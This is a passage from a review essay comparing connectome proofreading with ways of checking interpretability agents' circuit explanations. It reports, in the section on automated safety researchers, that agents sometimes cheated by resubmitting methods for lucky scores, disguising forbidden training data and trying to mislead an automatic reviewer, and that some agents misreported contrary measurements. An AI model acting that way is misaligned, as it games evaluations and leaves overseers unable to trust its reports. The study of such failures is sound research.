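Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still grows. The largest Gemma 3 model needs more than a thousand times as many neurons per token as the 235 features that Anthropic's dictionary used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison is uneven, since the dictionary left a fifth of the activity unexplained. Even so, a lab that switches to neurons has many more units to account for, though those units don't depend on a separate training run.

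The results may also depend on which texts are used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings about neurons hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The concern is reasonable, given how badly Anthropic's dictionary failed on the scrambled malware request.

### Wiring and function

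Interpretability researchers can settle some disagreements by experiment, which a connectome alone doesn't allow. A connectome is a static map of one dead animal, and the imaging destroys the tissue.

*A Path Already Walked* borrows three terms from neuroscience. Structural connectivity is the wiring, or in a model, the weights. Functional connectivity describes which parts tend to be active together. Effective connectivity describes how much changing one part affects another. A connectome provides only structural connectivity, while activation patching measures effective connectivity directly.

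The wiring alone explains little in a model too. Ameisen and colleagues' closest equivalent to a connectome is a table of prompt-independent weights between transcoder features. They found most of it hard to understand, partly because many of the weights are interference with no clear role. The weights became readable only after the team used activity data to narrow the table to features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems.

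### When other components compensate

Experiments that remove parts of a model can mislead when backup components take over from the ones removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. The model's preference for the right name was originally 2.57, and removing the three main heads that write that name changed it by only 0.28.

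Their method finds the backups by measuring every other head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A head's growth is how much the effect of removing it increases once the main heads are gone. If the effect is 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 without the main heads, the growth is 0.8. A head with an effect of 0.9 both times has a growth of zero, because it was important all along. Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The analyst still has to know the main heads beforehand. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, ranking by growth succeeded only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

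Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that these components are dormant backups at all. They propose that the components work against the main signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. To test this, they varied the signal's strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed) and measured each component's contribution E to the right answer:

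E(λ) = own + γ·λ

The constant "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 when the signal is normal, 0.5 when it is absent and 2 when it is reversed. A researcher who only compared the normal model with one where the signal was absent would see the component start to help, and might think it had switched on.

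Across four models, 68 of the 81 units tested had a reliable coupling of this kind, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads followed the same law. The other three did not, so a different mechanism is possible, and Gong and colleagues can't distinguish between the two because their test compares only two conditions. Under either mechanism, a small effect from removing one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

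Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but they could not predict whether a unit would help or oppose. An analyst could therefore use the weights to choose which components to remove together.

### Tools from network neuroscience

Some researchers want to describe a model's connections with the statistics that neuroscientists use for whole brains. *A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments, but it sets out what such a study must specify in advance: the nodes and connections, the prompts, and the behavior the graph should predict. Researchers also need a null model, a set of randomized graphs that keep basic properties such as the order of the layers and the density of connections. The paper proposes eight tests and gives the result that would count against each.

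| Idea | Prediction for language models | The idea fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Parts cluster tightly yet have short paths between them, more than in the null model, and data on hubs improves predictions | The score matches the null model and hubs add nothing to data on single units |
| Rich club | Highly connected parts connect mainly to each other and tend to be important | They do so no more than in the null model, or overlap with important parts only by chance |
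| Modules | Groups in the graph match known functions, such as copying or refusal | The match is no better than random |
| Mixed routing | A mixture of routing rules predicts behavior better than any single rule | One rule does as well |
| Motifs | Small recurring patterns distinguish fine-tuned models by behavior | The patterns disappear against a calibrated null model |
| Steering points | Parts that control theory selects overlap with those found by patching | The two sets have nothing in common |
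| Cost and efficiency | Trained models balance the two better than matched alternatives | Another reasonable definition of cost removes the effect |
| Changing states | Connection patterns recur as the model reads and are related to its behavior | The patterns don't predict behavior on new text |

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin took 16,384 transcoder features from each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models and connected the features that were active together over a million tokens of text. In both models, they found four properties known from the brain's cortex, including small-world structure and modules, at similar values.

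The resemblance is interesting, but power grids and networks of film actors also have small-world structure. Connections based on shared activity are functional, so they don't show that one feature influences another. Running the same analysis on a Gemma model with random weights would show how much of the resemblance comes from training and how much from the transcoder or the text.

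## AI agents that explain circuits, and how their explanations are checked

An algorithm like ACDC returns a list of components and connections, but someone still has to work out what each component does. For a single circuit, this has usually taken several researchers a long time. Some teams now give the job to an interpretability agent, an AI model that designs and runs experiments on another model and writes an explanation. The explanation is hard to check because a wrong one can sound as convincing as a right one.

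### An agent that studies one component at a time

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts and one component of a circuit that researchers have already located. It has four tools:

- **Logit lens:** converts activations inside the model directly into scores for possible next tokens, which can show what word a component promotes.
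- **Activation patching:** swaps in activations from a second prompt, which the agent can write itself.
- **Attention patterns:** show which earlier tokens an attention head draws on.
- **Token positions:** number the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim an experiment at the right word.

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses about them, and chooses experiments to test those hypotheses. For a head in the indirect object task, it wrote a new prompt about a company that sends a proposal to a client. If the head behaved as before, it was probably following grammatical roles rather than the idea of one person giving something to another. The agent stops when it gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Claude then groups the components at each token position by function, using only the agent's descriptions and evidence.

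Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
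| Tracking which box holds an object | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A second model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published group whose description fit best. The choice counted as correct if the component belonged to that group. The agent analyzed every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per analysis. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but not consistently.

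The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in a single pass. On average, this did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final answers with published ones can't detect what they added.

### Why agreement with published explanations is weak evidence

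Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from a large text collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. An agent that described this head accurately could have lost points for disagreeing with the experts. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also behaved differently from their published descriptions.

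The agent may also remember the published answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the groups of heads with their layer and head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. The agent's analysis didn't reveal that Claude knew the circuit, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Claude's explanations weren't perfect, even though it knew the published ones.

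To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and the shuffled value is 0.1, an equal mix (α = 0.5) gives 0.45. Accuracy fell substantially when α rose above 0.7, so Claude wasn't answering from memory alone. Accuracy barely changed below 0.7. Claude could have been relying on memory there, or it could have been using the real results, since the strongest signals may still stand out when they make up only 30 percent of the mixture. The test doesn't measure how much memory helped.

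A commenter on the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests a more direct check. Researchers would give a model only a paper's title and authors, ask it to recall as much of the paper as it can, and compare its answer with that of a model whose training ended before the paper appeared. The older model can only guess, so any additional correct detail from the newer one probably comes from memory.

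Guessing is a separate problem from memorization. Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm for the box-tracking task, although it gave no clear sign of having memorized the paper describing it. The few circuits that researchers have explained in detail mostly perform simple tasks, so there are few plausible answers. The scoring also makes guessing easier. The greater-than circuit has only two published groups, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

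### Swapping components to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a test of functional interchangeability that doesn't need a published explanation. If two attention heads have the same function, the model should behave almost the same when their weights are swapped.

One set of weights in an attention head, called KQ, determines which positions the head attends to. Another, called OV, determines what information it passes on from those positions. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the KQ weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed on 40 prompts. They then did the same with the OV weights. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two effects:

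distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which for one head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. If the head is closer to another group than to its own, the score is negative. The table shows the average score of each grouping.

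| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automatic methods beat random grouping on every task, but their average scores were mostly well below those of the published groups. Individual runs varied a lot. On the acronym task, the best run of each method scored 0.30, almost twice the score of the published groups. A lab could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping, without needing an expert's answer.

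The swap score doesn't always agree with expert opinion. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, groupings with higher swap scores tended to match the published groups better (a rank correlation of 0.74), but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (0.03). The published groups for colored objects had a swap score of only 0.02. Either those heads don't share functions, or the swap test can't detect the functions they share.

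The test checks only how an agent groups heads, so the agent could group the right heads and still be wrong about what they do. It also works only for attention heads. Two heads can seem interchangeable just because neither has much effect on the output, or because a backup head compensates for the swap. Heads with the same function can also seem not to be interchangeable if they are in different layers, since their weights may be suited to different inputs. Haklay and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

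### Circuits with known answers

If a model is built to contain a known circuit, an agent's explanation can be checked without relying on unreliable expert labels or on a published circuit that the agent may have memorized. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 such circuits with 163 components in total. Each circuit began as a short program, which software converted into a small transformer. The models' makers then retrained them so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. One model calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks.

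Their agent, HyVE, also studies one component at a time. It plans and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and then designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with up to three hypotheses per component. It gets up to five attempts to run its code at each stage. After studying every component, it assigns each one a role from a list of five and infers what the whole circuit does.

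| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Correct task for the whole circuit | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Quality of test plans, out of 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common role would be right 44 percent of the time. Writing an accurate description was harder than choosing a role. Two AI judges scored each description, giving half credit for partly correct ones, and the lower of the two scores counted. Human raters largely agreed with these scores on a small subset.

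The three commercial models rarely went wrong when forming hypotheses. On 17 components that people examined closely, the models' hypotheses averaged 1.94 out of 2 for following from the observations. The models failed more often during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as mismatched table dimensions. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans more often tested only part of the hypothesis. Better programming tools could fix many of GPT-5.4's failures, but it is harder to notice when a test runs without addressing the hypothesis.

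When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of circuits whose task the agent identified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents could often still infer the task without testing. The researchers also ran Claude Code, a general programming agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no prescribed steps. On 31 circuits, it identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the model, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct account of what a circuit does is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found out how the circuit does it.

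The researchers also ran HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model. Some of the circuit's ten components look important but have little effect. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the artificial circuits, described only one correctly and got seven wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that labs shouldn't choose an agent based only on its results on artificial circuits.

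### Agents that misread their own measurements

A later benchmark gives agents a simpler task but many more candidates to search. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature that best represents a given concept in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the open model Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote texts with and without the concept, measured which features were active, and each submitted one feature. The researchers compared it with a feature that experts had chosen.

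| Score, out of 100 for the first two rows | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Separating texts about the concept from other texts | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering the model's output toward the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

Kimi K3 scored best overall and at separating texts, while Grok 4.6 was best at steering. Agents were good at finding features that respond to a concept, but those features often had little effect on what the model wrote.

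Some agents designed a good test and then ignored the result. Claude Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, compared the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature with a higher activation on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Agents can also interpret such results correctly. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, it tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer". The activation was higher than on real sentences about cats, so it concluded that the candidate detected only the letters and rejected it.

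A person could catch the first two mistakes by checking a few numbers, without repeating the whole search. Proofreaders do something similar in focused merging.

This benchmark also depends partly on agreement with experts. GPT-5.6 Sol found another Portuguese feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's, with a steering score of 88.8 compared with 85.0. But the overall score includes a third measure, based on how strongly the feature is active compared with the rest of the dictionary:

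rank score = 100 × 2·r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

Here r is a feature's average rank on texts about the concept, with 1 for the most active feature. Sol's feature had an average rank number about 49 times the expert's, so its rank score was only 3.97. That reduced its overall score to 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the expert's feature. For a lab that wants to steer the model, Sol's choice was at least as good as the expert's, although a weakly active feature may represent the concept poorly.

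The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for examining a model's internals have not given agents a clear advantage in explaining its behavior over agents that work from prompts and outputs alone. These tools include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

### AI models as judges of research

If agents produce more explanations than people can read, labs will want other AI models to decide which ones deserve attention. The closest evidence on this kind of judgment comes from research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Models then had to pick which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the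 researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models scored close to chance. A model that guessed would get at least 55 pairs right about 4 percent of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about 54 percent of the time. The best score is therefore weak evidence that any of the models can judge proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

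People also found the task difficult. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a method would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only the preferences they felt strongly about. This raised agreement to 68 percent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points helped raise it to 77 percent. The models did poorly even though this filtering removed the closest calls from the benchmark.

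AI models do much better at research when they can learn from experiments whether an idea worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a similar advantage in safety research. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and shared the results. The score for each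 test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, its share of the possible improvement is 0.5. The researchers combined these shares across tests with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved half the possible improvement on two tests but none on a third scored zero overall. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one test.

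The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents never saw. For seven of the behaviors, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each human idea got only one attempt, with no revision after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

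The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. The system made each agent describe its method before training and locked the description before any results came in, so that the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An interpretability agent could lock its predictions in the same way before running an intervention.

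An experiment can settle whether removing a head changes the answer, but it can't by itself settle whether "name mover" is the best description of that head. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) divides work along the same line. AI agents do the tasks whose results anyone can measure, while people decide which measurements matter and interpret surprising results.

### What a record of corrections would contain

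Connectomics labs had a large set of expert decisions before they built an automatic reviewer. AutoProof, for example, learned from 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had made during their normal work.

The studies of circuit-explaining agents use much smaller datasets. Haklay and colleagues used six published circuits, and Khan and colleagues used 163 labeled components. An automatic reviewer would also need to learn from the hypotheses that researchers tried and rejected, but published analyses tend to present the final explanation and leave out most of the rejected ones.

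A useful record for circuits could contain the following:

| What to record | Counterpart in connectomics | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, component and prompts | The place in the image volume | Others can repeat the experiment |
| The explanation before and after a correction | The segmentation before and after an edit | Software can learn what was wrong |
| Explanations that experts accepted unchanged | Joins that proofreaders accepted | Software also needs correct examples |
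| Experiments, code and results, including failures | The images around the contact | A reviewer can see the evidence |
| The predicted result, locked before the experiment | No direct counterpart | Nobody can adjust it afterwards |
| A second expert's answer, with "cannot tell" as an option | Focused merging tasks given to several people | Unclear cases don't become false certainties |
| How the case was chosen | The share of correct joins among the candidates | Software can estimate how common errors are elsewhere |

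The decisions also need to be small enough for experts to agree on. Researchers could argue at length about whether something is a previous-token head, but they can quickly check whether it attends most to the previous token in at least 90 percent of ordinary texts. The head in Pythia-160M clearly doesn't. Khan and colleagues' raters answered two other useful questions: whether a hypothesis followed from the observations and whether the planned experiment would test it. Two raters scored each case, and the lower score counted. Such judgments may carry over to new models better than descriptions of individual heads, because they concern the reasoning rather than the contents of one model.

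If each judgment took 15 minutes, collecting 40,000 would take 10,000 hours, or five person-years at 2,000 hours a year. That is far less than the 44 person-years the male fly map took. Labs could save some of this time by recording corrections their researchers already make. Artificial circuits could supply more examples, because their answers are known in advance. But Gemini's poor results on Llama suggest that skill on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones. PATHFINDER's classifier likewise got much worse when all its bad examples were synthetic.

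An automatic reviewer would also learn the experts' mistakes. Such a record built from published circuits would have listed the "previous-token" label as correct, and the reviewer would have learned to reject the agent's more accurate description. Labs would need to test a random sample of the expert labels by experiment before training on them, and keep the disputed cases separate.

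## Reducing the errors that reach a reviewer

Even a good automatic reviewer leaves some cases for people. A lab can reduce the number of these cases by making the brain or model easier to map, or by reusing labels that people have already checked.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

When a damaged slice interrupts an axon, a proofreader can use only shape and position to judge where it continues. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, labels the cells, so software can directly compare the labels on two distant pieces.

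*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (2025) describes the first large test. Park, Sheridan and colleagues made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different chemical tag, and used viruses to carry them into a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The viruses infect neurons at random, so each labeled neuron makes a random subset of the 18 proteins, which spreads through its branches. That subset is the neuron's barcode, and 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 barcodes are possible.

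To read the barcodes, the team embedded slices of the brain in a gel and expanded them fivefold, which lets a light microscope resolve much finer detail. They stained a few proteins at a time, imaged them, washed the stain out and repeated this until they had imaged all 18.

During segmentation, the software treats a change of barcode as the boundary between two neighboring neurons, which prevents merge errors. It then averages the barcode over each piece and joins nearby pieces whose barcodes match.

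This second step repairs split errors but not merge errors. Suppose there were only four proteins, neuron A had the barcode 1100, and neuron B had 0110. A piece that merges them would have the barcode 1110, which matches neither neuron and might match a third. The team therefore started with pieces that contained few merge errors, as several electron microscopy projects have done.

Two neurons can also have the same barcode by chance. Of the 146 labeled cell bodies in the imaged volume, 80 percent had a barcode that no other cell body shared. The published counts imply that 20 of the 10,585 possible pairs matched, or about 1 in 530. At that rate, the chance that at least one of n wrong candidates has the right barcode is

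P = 1 − (1 − 1/530)ⁿ

The chance of a false match is 2 percent for 10 candidates, 17 percent for 100 and 85 percent for 1,000. Barcodes therefore work best when combined with position, and the software considers only joins across short distances of about 10 micrometers. It also compares how bright each protein is, so its rate of false matches may be lower than these figures.

### What PRISM has achieved so far

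The table shows the measured gains. Expected run length is given here as a share of the longest possible run.

| Step | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with barcodes | Expected run length | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| Segmentation with barcodes | Edits still needed | 1,466 | 690 |
| Joining pieces by barcode | Expected run length | 0.446 | 0.610 |
| Joining pieces by barcode | Variation of information from splits | 0.144 | 0.057 |
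| Joining pieces by barcode | Variation of information from merges | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Park and colleagues report an eightfold overall gain in expected run length. The gains for the two steps in the table multiply to only about fivefold, but their starting scores differ so much that they probably come from different test regions. The number of edits matters more for proofreading effort, and using barcodes during segmentation cut that number by just over half. Joining pieces by barcode then removed many splits but nearly tripled the merge score, and merge errors take longer to repair than splits.

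These results cover only barcoded neurons, and about half of the 298 cell bodies in the volume had no barcode. The eightfold gain is relative to a single-color light microscope image of the same tissue, so it doesn't show how PRISM compares with the best electron microscopy pipelines. The software rejoined real pieces across gaps of a few micrometers, but the main evidence that it can bridge hundreds of micrometers comes from simulated gaps.

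E11 Bio's projections go much further. In December 2024, Payne predicted that if barcode diversity and image volume each grew about tenfold a year, the cost of a mouse connectome would fall a hundredfold and a complete one would be finished within five years. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, again describe a path to connectomics at a hundredth of the cost. A whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger than the pilot volume, which was about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter.

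The barcodes would also have to become far more diverse. Park and colleagues estimate from simulations that the current 18 proteins would give only half of about 5,000 labeled cells a unique barcode. They suggest that 30 proteins could label every cell in a mouse brain uniquely. That would allow about 1.07 billion combinations, but even if all were equally common, about 6 percent of 70 million neurons would share a barcode with another neuron. Most of these could be distinguished by position. Getting barcodes into nearly every neuron may be a larger obstacle, since barcodes don't make an unlabeled axon easier to trace.

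### Training models to have small circuits

An AI lab has more control over what it maps, because it can train a model to be easier to understand. In most language models, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to nearly every input it could use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

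They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked with every other part of the model fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

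Another circuit was clear enough for Gao and colleagues to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. They therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

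The team spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each of three small circuits by hand, even though it had chosen them because they looked simple. One of Anthropic's attribution graphs takes only a few hours, but each of the team's explanations covers a whole task, includes attention and goes down to individual weights.

The computing power these models need is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its interpretability. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge. Frontier models are far larger, and Gao and colleagues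 don't expect sparse models ever to match them.

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators, called bridges, between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a model with only four layers. They suggest applying the method to one important kind of behavior in a large model, such as deception, instead of to the whole model.

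Limiting how many neurons are active at once is another way to get small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on each token. For 14 of the 15 individual predictions they studied, they found an accurate circuit of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Automatic descriptions of the model's neurons predicted when they were active with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a five-layer model whether the same ratio would hold in frontier models.

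### Small circuits can still be wrong

A smaller map saves review time only if it is accurate. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the weight-sparse experiments on English text and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. It also tested the circuit search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, although the original model had never learned this rule. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

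The search can also find the wrong mechanism for a real task. In one of the post's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the two names in the search examples always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Of 100 search runs, 77 reached the target performance. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong, whereas the original model was right 81 percent of the time. A reviewer who saw only the small, readable circuit and its score would probably have approved it.

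According to the post, these false circuits come from the search method rather than from sparse training. Its experiments also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values and checked that deleting a circuit badly damaged the model's performance. Running the search several times and testing the results on new kinds of prompts would expose many false circuits before a person spends a day on one.

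Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the choice of a task altogether by asking what single weights do across all text. Their software sets a weight to zero, finds where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a rule for those places. It then restores the weight only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

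Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002. The recovery is 0.8, the fraction of the increase that was undone. The software also tests restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover very little, and it rejects rules that apply to more than half of the text.

In one sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably worked on new text, and in another, 9.6 percent did. In two ordinary models, the shares were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. Sparse training helps a great deal by this measure, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still have no short explanation.

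### Reusing cell types from earlier flies

Fly researchers can avoid some review because much of it has already been done on another fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* linked 147,846 of the BANC fly's neurons to type labels from earlier maps or the literature, including 93.1 percent of the neurons in the central brain and nerve cord.

The team first transformed the neurons from earlier maps into the coordinates of the new one, so that matching cells would lie in about the same place. They then looked for matches in three ways:

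- A program called NBLAST compared the shapes of neurons, and people reviewed its matches.
- Another program aligned the two wiring diagrams, matching neurons that connect to the same kinds of partners.
- A new algorithm combined shape and connections.

This works because a fly's neurons have recognizable counterparts in other flies, as Dorkenwald and colleagues note. A mouse's neurons also belong to types, but an individual cell generally has no exact counterpart in another mouse. Mouse researchers can therefore reuse the definition of a type, but not a list of individual cells.

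A matched label doesn't show whether the neuron's branches are complete, so BANC's proofreaders still had to correct the segmentation.

Matching is hardest where the two flies differ or where one of the maps is poor. The BANC team attributes its unmatched neurons to variation in shape between datasets, which can come from genes, chance during development, or errors in the images and reconstruction. BANC lacks the lamina, so about 9,390 cells have no counterpart in BANC, and neurons that extend into the lamina are incomplete. Damage to the nerves from the antennae made some nearby cells harder to identify.

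The earlier labels can also be wrong. The hemibrain's makers had defined 5,235 types by shape and then used connections to split some of them further, which produced 640 connectivity types. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* found only 14 percent of these finer types in FlyWire's brain. About 90 percent of the hemibrain types were new proposals based on one side of one fly's brain, so some of the finer distinctions may have been peculiar to that fly or its map.

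The researchers responded by treating every hemibrain type as a prediction, which they accepted only if they could find a distinct group of neurons with the same properties on both sides of the FlyWire brain. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, the preprint of the same study, reports that most fly cell types passed such comparisons, but that the team could not reliably find many hemibrain types again. The team therefore began to define types from several brains together, which takes more work at first but keeps one animal's oddities out of the labels that later projects copy.

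### Carrying feature labels to another model

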